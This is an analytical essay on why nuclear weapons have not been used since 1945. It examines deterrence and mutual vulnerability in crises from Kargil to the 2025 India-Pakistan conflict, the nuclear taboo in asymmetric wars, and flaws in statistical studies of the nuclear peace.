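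The fighting grew over the next three nights. India accused Pakistan of launching waves of drones, which Pakistan denied, and Indian drones attacked Pakistani air-defence radars. On the night of 9–10 May India hit at least eleven sites, including an airbase close enough to Islamabad for the explosions to wake people there. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. A ceasefire took effect on the afternoon of 10 May. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the fighting the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil.

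Both governments kept the fighting limited, however. Clary found no evidence that either country's piloted aircraft entered the other's airspace. Ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir, where neither army tried to keep new territory. Fewer than 200 people died. The Indian Air Force denied rumours, based on doubtful videos, that India had bombed a nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills. The airbase near Islamabad is in the same military district as the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations, but it is more than a kilometre from the headquarters' offices.

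India and Pakistan each had between 150 and 200 warheads during the May 2025 crisis, so neither could have been confident of disarming the other. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from both countries. She used a scheme by Bell and Julia MacDonald that sorts nuclear crises by how strong the incentive is to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. The scheme predicts the stability-instability paradox when the incentive is weak and control is good. If control is weak too, it predicts that leaders will compete in taking risks, as Schelling described. McClafferty concluded that the 2025 crisis was a severe case of the paradox, in which both sides took greater conventional risks because they thought they could control escalation.

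Many Pakistani experts reject that description. Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early enough to rule out a large conventional war, so these experts see its deterrent as a way to deny India the room it thinks it has to fight. After the ceasefire, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, declared that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". Pakistani officials replied that their deterrent had worked and that India had gained little. The events of the four-day conflict support both claims. A government that believes it has managed escalation successfully may go further next time. India sent troops across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019 and struck far more widely in 2025. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* describes this as a growing willingness to fight beneath the nuclear threshold.

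The role of nuclear fear in ending the crisis is unclear. On 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, US Vice President J. D. Vance called Modi after receiving alarming intelligence and warned him that dramatic escalation was highly likely. The next morning, reports emerged that Pakistan's prime minister had summoned the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister denied this a few hours later. Pakistan may have been signalling to India, or to Washington in the hope of American mediation. Clary judged that there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between the two countries.

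### Russia, NATO and Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "you have never seen in history". Russia and the United States each have a large second-strike force, so mutual vulnerability is much more certain here than in the other cases.

American leaders said openly that the risk of nuclear war restrained them. In March 2022 President Biden ruled out fighting Russia in Ukraine because, he said, direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III. NATO also refused Ukrainian requests for a no-fly zone. In October Biden said that nobody could be sure what would follow the use of even one nuclear weapon and that it could end in Armageddon. Russia was cautious too. In the first years of the war, it did not bomb the depots in Poland through which Western weapons reached Ukraine.

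Putin's warnings were much less effective at deterring indirect help. The United States at first refused to supply rockets that could reach far into Russia, but by late 2024 it was letting Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. NATO governments increased their support in steps, which let them see how Russia reacted before going further. *Just Like Yesterday?* cites analysts who argue that Russia's arsenal made the invasion easier to begin because it protected Russia against outside intervention. If they are right, fear of retaliation kept the nuclear powers from fighting each other but left a country without nuclear weapons exposed to attack. Fear of Ukrainian nuclear retaliation can't explain why Russia has not used nuclear weapons on Ukraine, since Ukraine has none.

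Across these cases, the amount of fighting was only loosely related to the certainty of retaliation. The United States had a far better chance of disarming its rival in 1962 than India had in 1999, yet the Cuban crisis caused one combat death and the Kargil conflict caused hundreds. Leaders seem to have fought more readily where they could confine the fighting to a remote area or a narrow set of targets. This fits the argument that fear of losing control restrains leaders, though six cases with very different stakes are a weak basis for comparison.

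### Why did the superpowers keep competing?

None of these crises ended in nuclear use, but the theory of the nuclear revolution also predicts that the superpowers would lose interest in military advantage once both were vulnerable. *The Revolution that Failed* (Green, 2020), a study of American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979, shows that the United States did not lose interest.

Green reviewed about 20,000 pages of documents from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. He found that the United States kept buying weapons able to destroy Soviet missiles in hardened silos, planned for a long nuclear war, and at times pursued missile and civil defences, even while negotiating limits on nuclear forces in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). According to the theory, these talks should have been easy, since neither side had anything to lose, but they achieved little beyond high ceilings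 on the number of weapons. One possible reason appears in a document Green cites, in which James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, told his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that they made agreements harder to verify. Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 sympathetic to the idea of mutual vulnerability, but within about a year his administration was also pursuing counterforce weapons.

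Advocates of the theory had long known that American policy did not follow their advice, and they usually blamed domestic politics. In this older explanation, the armed services wanted bigger budgets and more weapons, politicians and contractors supported them, and even presidents who understood the stalemate could not resist the pressure. The arms competition served its promoters, they thought, but was irrational for the country.

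Green's documents contain little evidence of this. Civilian leaders chose to compete because they thought the balance was delicate. They worried that new technology might expose American forces, and they suspected that Soviet leaders did not accept the stalemate. They also believed that the United States was better at improving weapons than at building them in large numbers, so capping numbers by treaty and competing on quality made sense to them. Green thinks this approach strengthened alliances and forced the Soviet Union to spend money protecting its forces.

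The documents also suggest that the stalemate was less secure than most scholars had assumed. A former senior intelligence official told Green and a co-author that in the 1970s the United States could have sunk every deployed Soviet missile submarine "on a signal". In 1976 two State Department officials estimated that, with a planned new missile, an American first strike in the mid-1980s could destroy nearly 90 percent of Soviet strategic warheads, which they called a close approximation of a disarming strike. But if the Soviet Union had 8,000 warheads, about 800 would remain, many times the number that planners thought enough to devastate the United States. Some of those could not have been launched, but an American president could hardly have relied on that.

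Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, debated these findings with Green. Glaser, whose work Green attacks, accepted that Soviet leaders had some reason to doubt that their retaliatory force would last, and that the theory would need qualification. He found the American evidence less convincing, because officials in the documents often praised counterforce weapons but seldom asked how many Soviet warheads would survive, or how the Soviet Union would respond during the years it took to build the weapons. Cunningham similarly found no explanation of how a bigger arsenal would help in a crisis if the Soviet Union could still destroy several American cities. Green answered that competition could bring benefits in peacetime even if the stalemate never broke, because allies and rivals reacted to the competition.

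The domestic explanation still has some support. Glaser pointed to the failure to ban missiles with several separately aimed warheads. By one account, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, dropped the idea because the Pentagon opposed it. Green objected that this account is second-hand and that the declassified record shows a different reason, which is that Nixon's advisers feared Congress would never end a pause in testing. But the military had more power over the details of war plans than Green allows. In a roundtable introduced by Mahnken in *Book Review Roundtable*, the political scientist Scott Sagan recounts how a 1974 directive required planners to prepare options that spared Soviet cities. Officials discovered in the 1980s that the planners had defined "city" so narrowly that these options would have obliterated the cities anyway.

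Sagan's main objection is that the theory was never meant to predict American behaviour. Waltz, Jervis and Glaser were telling governments what they ought to do, so evidence that governments ignored them does not refute the theory. This is fair to much of their writing, which openly criticised American policy. But it does not defend the theory as an explanation of events, because if leaders did not accept that the stalemate was permanent, the peace cannot have depended on their accepting it.

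### Other critics, and what they concede

Three other books reviewed in *Just Like Yesterday?* also challenge the theory of the nuclear revolution. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that mutual vulnerability is hard to achieve and can be lost, partly because weapons have become more accurate. They also think a small arsenal can endanger its owner once a war begins, because it gives the enemy both a reason and an opportunity to strike first. The historian Francis Gavin stresses that the United States was never content to live with other countries' deterrents, and worked to stop even friendly states from getting the bomb because a nuclear-armed state is harder to influence. He also writes that nuclear weapons themselves caused the most dangerous crises of the Cold War. Bell argues that nuclear weapons give states more freedom to pursue goals they already had, so that some become more aggressive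 and others stand by their allies more firmly.

The theory's critics all concede that major war has become less likely, but some do so more firmly than others. Lieber and Press write that "no two nuclear-armed states have fought a major war against each other". Gavin accepts that the theory's most important prediction was right, and Bell calls the theory a powerful explanation of the absence of great-power war. Green agrees that the record fits the theory but points out that it also fits explanations based on the distribution of power or on trade.

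Avey observes that the critics do little to justify this concession and that their own arguments undermine it. If states can escape vulnerability, misjudge the balance and disagree about who is defending the status quo, it is unclear why they haven't fought. Avey attributes their restraint to fear of inadvertent escalation. Leaders who compete hard in peacetime may know little about how their forces would behave on alert, and what they learn as war approaches frightens them. The competition that the critics describe adds to this fear, because a state that doubts its arsenal would survive has good reason to disperse its weapons and raise their readiness in a crisis.

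Green had raised the difficulty for any such account that, if leaders might lose control in war, the same failings could also threaten deterrence in peacetime. The argument also risks fitting any outcome, since one can say after any war that the fear was too low and after any peace that it was high enough. Avey partly avoids this second problem by naming conditions that an observer could check beforehand. He notes that at Kargil the fighting was remote, India had firm control of its weapons, and the two governments had clear red lines and ways to communicate. These conditions should have made inadvertent escalation less likely, and a war did occur.

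### Which predictions fail

The prediction that arms racing will stop has failed badly for the United States and, to a lesser extent, for the Soviet Union, and it is failing again now. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes nuclear-armed states in 2026 as investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. The United States is building up its missile defences, and France has announced a larger arsenal. The prediction that arms control would be easy has been no more accurate.

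China was the best case for the theory for several decades. It kept a small arsenal meant only for retaliation and did not try to match the superpowers. Cunningham suggests that the nuclear revolution succeeded in shaping Chinese policy. Green admits that he cannot explain China's Cold War policy, but says its present build-up fits his own theory unless China stops well short of being able to destroy American society.

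The theory's prediction that crises will be rare is harder to judge. The worst superpower crises came before mutual vulnerability was secure, so they hardly test the prediction. But India and Pakistan have had repeated crises since 1998, and in most of them each side thought it was resisting the other's aggression.

Non-use does not depend on any of these predictions. A government can buy better missiles to reassure its allies and still think it would be mad to launch them. The American records Green studied contain many blunt admissions of stalemate. Trachtenberg, who otherwise found Green's book convincing, asked whether the prospect of even a handful of surviving Soviet weapons would not have been enough to stop an American first strike.

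Competition can weaken the mutual vulnerability on which deterrence rests. Based on Green's evidence, Castillo (2021), in *The Cold Comfort of Mutually Assured Destruction*, thinks the United States might have avoided complete destruction in a war with the Soviet Union, though not terrible losses. He doubts that this gave it much bargaining power. But he thinks it could make a crisis more dangerous, because striking first is futile when neither side can limit the damage but becomes more tempting when it might save part of the country.

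### What the crises leave uncertain

Leaders have reasons both to exaggerate and to deny the role of nuclear danger. Biden's warnings about a world war also helped him resist demands for intervention. Modi had just ordered strikes on a nuclear-armed neighbour and would have looked reckless had he admitted fearing its weapons. Recordings and private letters like those from the Cuban crisis are more reliable, but historians have far more of them for the United States than for the Soviet Union or China, and almost none for the most recent crises.

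Studying only recorded crises may make deterrence look weaker than it is. If fear of retaliation works perfectly, no leader starts a crisis, and historians have little to study. The crises on record are those in which somebody thought the risk was worth running. But counting every rivalry without a crisis as a success for deterrence would overstate its effect, since some rivals may simply not want to fight.

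The possibility that luck prevented nuclear use is the hardest to deal with. On 27 October 1962, the day a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by accident. The same day, American crews dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to dissuade him. In November 1979, a training exercise loaded into an American warning computer looked like a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

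Sagan thinks such incidents test the theory better than American procurement does, because they show whether competition made accidental war more likely, but they are difficult to interpret. Petrov doubted the satellites because, as he later explained, nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. His reasoning relied on deterrence, since such a small attack would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Mutual vulnerability made this false alarm less dangerous. It did not have that effect on the submarine, where a few tired men who had lost contact with Moscow had to guess whether a war had already begun.

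The long record of non-use sets only a loose limit on this danger. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1 percent in every year since then, the chance of having no attack in all 77 years would have been 46 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would have been about 21 percent. The same history could therefore have resulted from very reliable deterrence or from moderate luck.

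## Wars in which no nuclear retaliation was likely

If fear of retaliation alone restrained leaders, nuclear-armed states should have used the bomb more freely against opponents that could not retaliate in kind. In a 1999 article, Tannenwald pointed to two anomalies. First, nuclear states held back even when the opponent had no nuclear weapons, or too few to matter. The United States held back during its monopoly and for several years afterwards, then in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War. Britain did the same in the Falklands in 1982, as did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Second, states without nuclear weapons attacked states that had them. China attacked American forces in Korea, North Vietnam fought the United States for years, Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel.

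Nuclear states did not use their nuclear weapons in these wars even though retaliation was unlikely, which is direct evidence against the claim that fear of retaliation is enough to explain non-use. The attacks by non-nuclear states are evidence against a broader claim, that a nuclear arsenal protects its owner from conventional war. Those attacks are relevant to non-use mainly as evidence of what other governments expected.

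### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States fought no war in these years, so it had few occasions to use the bomb. The most serious came in June 1948, when Soviet forces cut the land routes to the Western sectors of Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. In July he refused to give the armed services custody of the bombs, telling officials that the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out women and children. In September he told his defence secretary, James Forrestal, that he prayed he would never have to decide to use it, but that he would if necessary.

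The United States then had only about fifty bombs, and American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe if war came. Soviet leaders could therefore have retaliated for an atomic attack with conventional forces. Avey's *Tempting Fate*, a 2019 book on why non-nuclear states confront nuclear ones, includes the Soviet–American tensions of 1946 to 1948 as a dispute that never escalated to war. The monopoly years show that a state can refrain from using nuclear weapons without fearing nuclear retaliation, but they show little more, because Truman never faced a war in those years in which the bomb was an obvious option.

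### Korea under Truman and Eisenhower

In 1950 Truman faced a war in which nuclear retaliation was unlikely. North Korea invaded the South in June, and at the end of November Chinese troops entered the war in force and threatened the American-led army with disaster. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but could do little harm to the United States.

Truman and his advisers discussed atomic weapons on and off for the first year of the Korean War. General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the field, wanted to use them, as did some weapons specialists in the Pentagon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against it because they thought the stockpile was too small to use up in Asia when Europe mattered more, saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive atomic attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. The State Department worried about opinion abroad. One of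 its officials warned in November 1950 that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman let slip at a press conference that its use was under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

In one episode the bomb had a clear military use. According to Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, the air force chief of staff dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal on a dam on the Yalu River and barely marked it. The chief of staff reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one. Truman later gave both a moral reason and fear of a wider war, saying that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people and could not give "the order for a Third World War". He still did not rule out atomic weapons altogether. In April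 1951 his administration authorized General Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, to carry out an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, dismissed such scruples in talks with his advisers. His National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea seven times that spring. Eisenhower suggested the Kaesong area as a good target and insisted that atomic weapons were just another weapon in the arsenal. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to break down what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. On 31 March the two men agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". Dulles conceded that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given world opinion at the time.

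Eisenhower can hardly have been bluffing to frighten China, since these meetings were private. In May the council approved a plan to attack China if the peace talks failed. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and then hit them with atomic weapons. The attack was planned for the following year, but the two sides signed an armistice in July. Tannenwald accepts that non-use in 1953 was partly luck, since China agreed to terms before Eisenhower had to decide, but she credits the emerging taboo with preventing casual use of the bomb and gaining time.

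### Vietnam

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons, though it had plenty of them and dropped conventional bombs with the combined explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that low-yield nuclear weapons could have hit ports, bridges, railways and airfields decisively, perhaps with fewer deaths than the war actually caused. He recalled that fear of Russian or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use them.

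Kennedy and Johnson gave little serious thought to using nuclear weapons. In a 1964 discussion of options, McNamara said he could not imagine a case in which they would be considered. At a conference in 1997, he insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with their non-use and that using them had been "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable". The Joint Chiefs were more willing to consider nuclear use, and argued in March 1964 that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese intervention.

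American officials looked most closely at using nuclear weapons in Vietnam early in 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged a Marine base at Khe Sanh. General William Westmoreland, the American commander there, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington soon shut it down for fear of a leak, but rumours spread anyway and caused a public outcry. President Johnson repeatedly asked his generals to assure him they could hold the base with conventional forces, because he did not want to have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

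Richard Nixon had fewer qualms about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 Kissinger and a few aides drew up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that included possible nuclear strikes on the supply routes to the south. A separate study examined nuclear strikes on the railways from China. Nixon cancelled Duck Hook after huge protests that October. He wrote that using nuclear weapons or bombing dikes would have caused an uproar that damaged American foreign policy everywhere, including his hopes for better relations with Moscow and Beijing. The evidence on Nixon is weaker than that on Eisenhower, because much of it comes from memoirs and the journalist Seymour Hersh, and Kissinger denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in a concrete crisis.

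### Afghanistan and the Gulf

The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989, lost about 15,000 soldiers and withdrew without defeating the rebels. Tannenwald and the political scientist T. V. Paul both count this as restraint that fear of retaliation cannot explain. In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (1995), Paul suggests that Soviet leaders may have feared upsetting the nuclear balance with the United States or losing the allegiance of smaller states. In these articles, neither scholar cites any record of a Soviet discussion of nuclear use. Soviet forces were fighting scattered guerrillas in the mountains, who offered few targets for a nuclear weapon, so the case provides almost no evidence about motives.

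The record for the 1991 Gulf War is much fuller. In October 1990, after Iraq had occupied Kuwait, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about nuclear options. Powell replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." Cheney wanted an answer, so Powell had a small group work one out, as he recounts in his memoirs. The group found that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage one Iraqi armoured division spread out in the desert. In December President George H. W. Bush decided privately that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. His administration left Iraq uncertain about this, a policy Secretary of State James Baker called "calculated ambiguity". American and allied ships in the Gulf were carrying nearly a thousand nuclear weapons at the time.

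Officials gave several reasons for not using nuclear weapons. An army planner said the United States would lose the moral high ground, and the CIA director, William Webster, thought breaking a 45-year-old taboo would appal the world. The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". The coalition also expected to win with conventional weapons, and it did so.

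### Why weaker states attacked

Paul counted ten significant wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states up to 1991, and the non-nuclear side started five of them. He examined two closely, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973 and the Argentine invasion of the Falklands in April 1982.

Egyptian leaders knew about Israel's nuclear programme, which by one account had produced 20 to 25 weapons. They planned to cross the Suez Canal, break the Israeli defensive line and stop there, hoping the superpowers would then force Israel to negotiate. President Anwar Sadat and his advisers believed that Israel would not use nuclear weapons to hold the Sinai, which it had occupied since 1967, but might use them if its population were in grave danger. In Argentina, the ruling junta considered the possibility of a British nuclear attack and dismissed it as highly improbable, reasoning that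 it would provoke worldwide anger and that the superpowers would intervene.

Paul attributes both calculations largely to a taboo. The Argentine reasoning fits this explanation, although the junta did not expect Britain to fight and so had little reason to think hard about how it would fight. The Egyptian reasoning fits less well, because Sadat's advisers thought Israel would hold back only while the Sinai, which was not worth a nuclear attack, was at stake, and expected that restraint to end if Tel Aviv were threatened. Paul's evidence on both governments' nuclear thinking relies heavily on interviews and letters from 1990, years after the events.

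Avey's explanation relies more on self-interest. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Monopoly*, the first chapter of his book, he argues that a non-nuclear state attacks when it believes it can ensure that using nuclear weapons would do its opponent more harm than good. It limits its own actions and gambles that they will not provoke nuclear use. It can also make nuclear use less attractive to the opponent by seeking outside support, holding chemical weapons in reserve or appealing to norms against nuclear use. On this account, Israel's arsenal did deter Egypt, but only from a larger war. This resolves most of the second anomaly, because the deterrence explanation never required nuclear weapons to prevent small attacks. It does not resolve the first, because Egypt still needed a reason to expect that Israel would not respond with a weapon Egypt could not match.

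### Could a patron have retaliated?

Deterrence theorists have several replies to the first anomaly. The closest to the original theory is that the victim might have had a nuclear-armed protector. China signed an alliance with the Soviet Union in February 1950, and both countries supplied North Korea and North Vietnam. An American president considering an attack on any of these states had to take a possible Soviet response into account.

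Evidence from both Asian wars gives this some support, including Truman's remark about a third world war. In May 1953 Eisenhower told his National Security Council that he was very anxious about Soviet air attacks on Japan's almost undefended cities. In February 1965 the undersecretary of state, George Ball, warned Johnson that using nuclear weapons on China would create "probably irresistible pressures for a major Soviet involvement". In a secret 1967 report for the Pentagon, four civilian scientists concluded that nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage in Vietnam, and that American ports and bases there would be very exposed if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons.

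Most American officials thought Soviet retaliation unlikely in both Korea and Vietnam. Tannenwald finds that during the Korean War, American leaders agreed that the Soviet Union would not yet risk a world war, and that Eisenhower and Dulles discussed public opinion far more than Soviet retaliation. Most officials also thought that a wider war in Vietnam would probably not bring the Soviet Union in.

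A deterrence theorist can answer that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter, because the harm from retaliation would far outweigh any gain from nuclear use. But American leaders did not always act as if this were true. The authority given to Ridgway in 1951 and the plan approved in May 1953 both provided for atomic attacks on China, the Soviet Union's main ally. If a slight risk of Soviet retaliation was enough to stop American leaders, they should have rejected those plans too. They might have decided against the attacks when the moment came, but there is no way to check.

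The reply that a nuclear-armed patron might have retaliated also covers only some of the cases. Before 1949, the Soviet Union had no patron that could have retaliated for it with nuclear weapons. The Afghan rebels received American arms, but nobody expected the United States to start a nuclear war for them. In November 1990 the Soviet Union voted at the United Nations to authorise force against Iraq, its former client.

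Some of the retaliation that leaders feared in these wars was non-nuclear. The Soviet army might have marched into Western Europe in 1948, China might have sent troops into Vietnam, and Iraq had chemical weapons. A leader who holds back for such reasons is still deterred, but this is not mutual vulnerability, and a state without nuclear weapons could benefit from it too.

### Too few targets and too few bombs

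The other replies do not depend on retaliation. One is that nuclear weapons had little military use in these wars. This is probably enough to explain non-use in Afghanistan. Colin Powell's study supports it for the Gulf, although Tannenwald regards massed troops and buried bunkers in a desert as unusually good targets.

Military officers disagreed about whether Korea had suitable targets for the bomb, and their answers tended to match, suspiciously, whether they wanted to use it. Hardly anyone argued that there were excellent targets but that the United States should not attack them. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University told MacArthur that many large targets existed but that his forces were badly prepared to attack them. B-29s would have had to fly from Japan or Okinawa, and practice runs that autumn showed how hard it was to find enemy troops in time.

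Tannenwald argues that moral inhibition was partly responsible for the poor preparation, because Truman's dislike of the bomb had slowed planning for its use on the battlefield. Two generals who lobbied for nuclear use, Kenneth Nichols and James Gavin, made similar complaints. Gavin wrote that the summer of 1950 had offered worthwhile nuclear targets "if we had had the moral courage". The argument is plausible but hard to test. Small post-war budgets and a weapon designed for cities would also have slowed planning, and if any practical obstacle can be attributed to a taboo, no evidence could count against that explanation.

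Better evidence against the military reply comes from Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND. In 1965 he described hypothetical weapons to State Department planners, including one in which a nuclear explosion high above the battlefield would drive metal projectiles into the target, so that the damage on the ground would be purely conventional. In another, the explosion would take place inside the United States. By his account, the planners found the ideas technically interesting but opposed all of them. Their objection cannot have been to the weapons' effects. Cohen was an enthusiast recalling his own failed attempt to promote these ideas, but he had no obvious reason to invent the planners' reaction.

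The shortage of bombs helps explain American restraint in the early years, but not later. The American stockpile grew from about 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, by which time Eisenhower had enough to spare for Korea. The shortage is indirectly connected to deterrence, since the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the bombs to deter or fight the Soviet Union in Europe. But they were worried about running short of their own weapons rather than about another country's weapons.

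### Precedent and reputation

The last reply is that leaders feared setting a precedent. If the United States had won a war by using nuclear weapons, other nuclear states might have done the same and more countries would have wanted the bomb. This would explain the planners' reaction to Cohen, since even a harmless nuclear explosion would have broken the pattern of non-use. Tannenwald finds little sign of this fear in the 1950s. It became common only after the spread of nuclear weapons became a political issue in the early 1960s, so it helps explain non-use in Vietnam and the Gulf but not in Korea.

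Fear of setting a precedent partly resembles fear of retaliation, because both are fears of being attacked. A president may worry that if the United States uses nuclear weapons, a state that lacks them today will learn that their use is allowed and one day use them on Americans. Since that attack would come later and from an unknown country, the worry does not depend on whether the present opponent can hit back.

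Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, argues that nuclear states have deterred themselves because the horrifying effects of nuclear weapons would ruin the reputation of any state that used them. He calls this restraint a tradition and says it only partly explains non-use against non-nuclear states. He considers "taboo" too strong a word because a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states write plans for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises.

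Whether the restraint came from a taboo or a tradition matters little for the deterrence explanation, because neither depends on retaliation. It is more important that damage to a country's reputation is not a purely material harm. Dulles and Nixon apparently saw nothing wrong with using the bomb and, as far as the record shows, held back because so many other people thought it was wrong. Explaining their restraint by self-interest still leaves open why foreign governments and American voters would have punished them for a nuclear attack but tolerated conventional bombing that killed far more people than a few small nuclear weapons would have.

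### How much of the record mutual vulnerability covers

None of these wars is a perfect test. The United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in the Gulf War, but it also had little need for nuclear weapons. In Vietnam the need was greater, but a faint risk of Soviet or Chinese involvement remained. Destroying the Yalu dam had a clear military purpose, but the account depends on Rusk's memory, and Truman was worried about a world war. A determined defender of deterrence can explain away each case, but the explanation differs each time and usually has nothing to do with retaliation. Fear of retaliation is therefore not enough to explain non-use as a whole.

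If we count wars, mutual vulnerability covers a small minority of the occasions on which a state at war left its nuclear weapons unused. Paul's list has ten wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and it stops in 1991. Clary's chronology has only three episodes of serious fighting between nuclear-armed states, and in one of them, the Soviet–Chinese clashes of 1969, China may not have been able to retaliate. Counting pairs of countries gives a smaller share. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs with each other and 1,656 with the other members of the United Nations, so at most about 2 percent of the pairs in which a nuclear attack was possible could be mutually vulnerable. That share is misleadingly small, because most non-nuclear countries have no quarrel with a nuclear state.

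Mutual vulnerability explains much more of nuclear non-use when cases are weighted by what was at stake. For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held the great majority of the world's nuclear weapons and aimed them mainly at each other. A war between them would have killed more people than all the other wars together.

The asymmetric wars do not refute the deterrence explanation for cases where both sides could retaliate. They show that leaders can hold back for other reasons, but fear of retaliation could still be enough on its own whenever it is present. Tannenwald calls deterrence a compelling account of why the superpowers did not attack each other after the late 1950s, and she chose her cases to avoid it. But the asymmetric wars do make the peace between nuclear rivals harder to interpret. Whatever kept Johnson from using nuclear weapons on North Vietnam, which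 could not retaliate, presumably also made him less willing to use them on the Soviet Union. Non-use between the superpowers may therefore have had two causes, each sufficient alone, and it cannot all be credited to mutual vulnerability.

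## Statistical studies of nuclear weapons and war

The superpowers' restraint may have had several causes, and studying a single rivalry cannot separate them. Political scientists have tried to do so by comparing how often many pairs of states fight, some with nuclear weapons and some without. Because no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, the results provide evidence about whether nuclear-armed rivals avoid war, but only indirect evidence about why the weapons have not been used.

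### Comparing pairs of states

The teaching text *Dyadic Models of Conflict* explains the standard design. Each row of the dataset is one pair of countries in one year, such as France and Germany in 1955, and a statistical model estimates the probability of conflict from the pair's characteristics. One column records whether the two countries went to war. Most researchers take their data on wars from the Correlates of War project, which counts a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. Many also study militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Other columns record characteristics such as distance, alliances and relative strength, so that researchers do not attribute to nuclear weapons a peace that geography would have produced anyway.

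The usual model is a logistic regression. If p is the probability of war in a given row, and N is 1 when both states have nuclear weapons and 0 otherwise, the model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × N + (terms for the other columns)

The researcher wants to estimate b, the effect of nuclear weapons on the log odds of war. If b is zero, nuclear weapons make no difference, and if it is negative, they divide the odds of war by e to the power −b.

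*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that disputes and war were both more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war fell sharply, but the states still took risks in less intense disputes. Rauchhaus interpreted this combination as support for the stability-instability paradox.

By this estimate, pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Few effects in politics are that large. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reexamined the question using methods they considered more appropriate and found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war.

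### Where the 2.7 million came from

The disagreement is mostly about arithmetic. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, sets out the counts in Rauchhaus's data:

| | Pair-years without war | Pair-years with war |
|---|---|---|
| Both states nuclear-armed | 805 | 0 |
| All other pairs | 454,752 | 62 |

The bottom row shows about one war per 7,300 pair-years. At that average rate, nuclear pairs would have fought about 0.11 wars in 805 pair-years, with about a 90 percent chance of fighting none. So the absence of war between them is roughly what one would expect even if nuclear weapons had no effect.

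A regression estimates b by searching for the value that makes the observed data most probable. If nuclear weapons cut the risk of war tenfold, the chance of seeing no wars in the top row rises from 90 to about 99 percent, and if they cut it a thousandfold, the chance is 99.99 percent. A larger reduction always fits the data slightly better, so there is no best estimate. The software keeps lowering b until the improvement is too small to register, then reports the last value. The reported b of about −14.8, which corresponds to a 2.7-million-fold reduction, therefore depends far more on the software's stopping rule than on how states behaved.

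Statisticians call this problem separation, because one variable perfectly separates the cases with no events from the rest. Separation also makes the usual significance test useless, because that test divides the estimate by its standard error. *Hypothesis Tests under Separation* (Rainey 2023) shows that the standard error grows faster than the estimate as b heads towards infinity, so the test can never find a significant effect if the calculation is precise enough. In the paper's deliberately absurd example, a treatment perfectly predicts 500 successes and 500 failures, yet standard software returns a p-value of 0.998.

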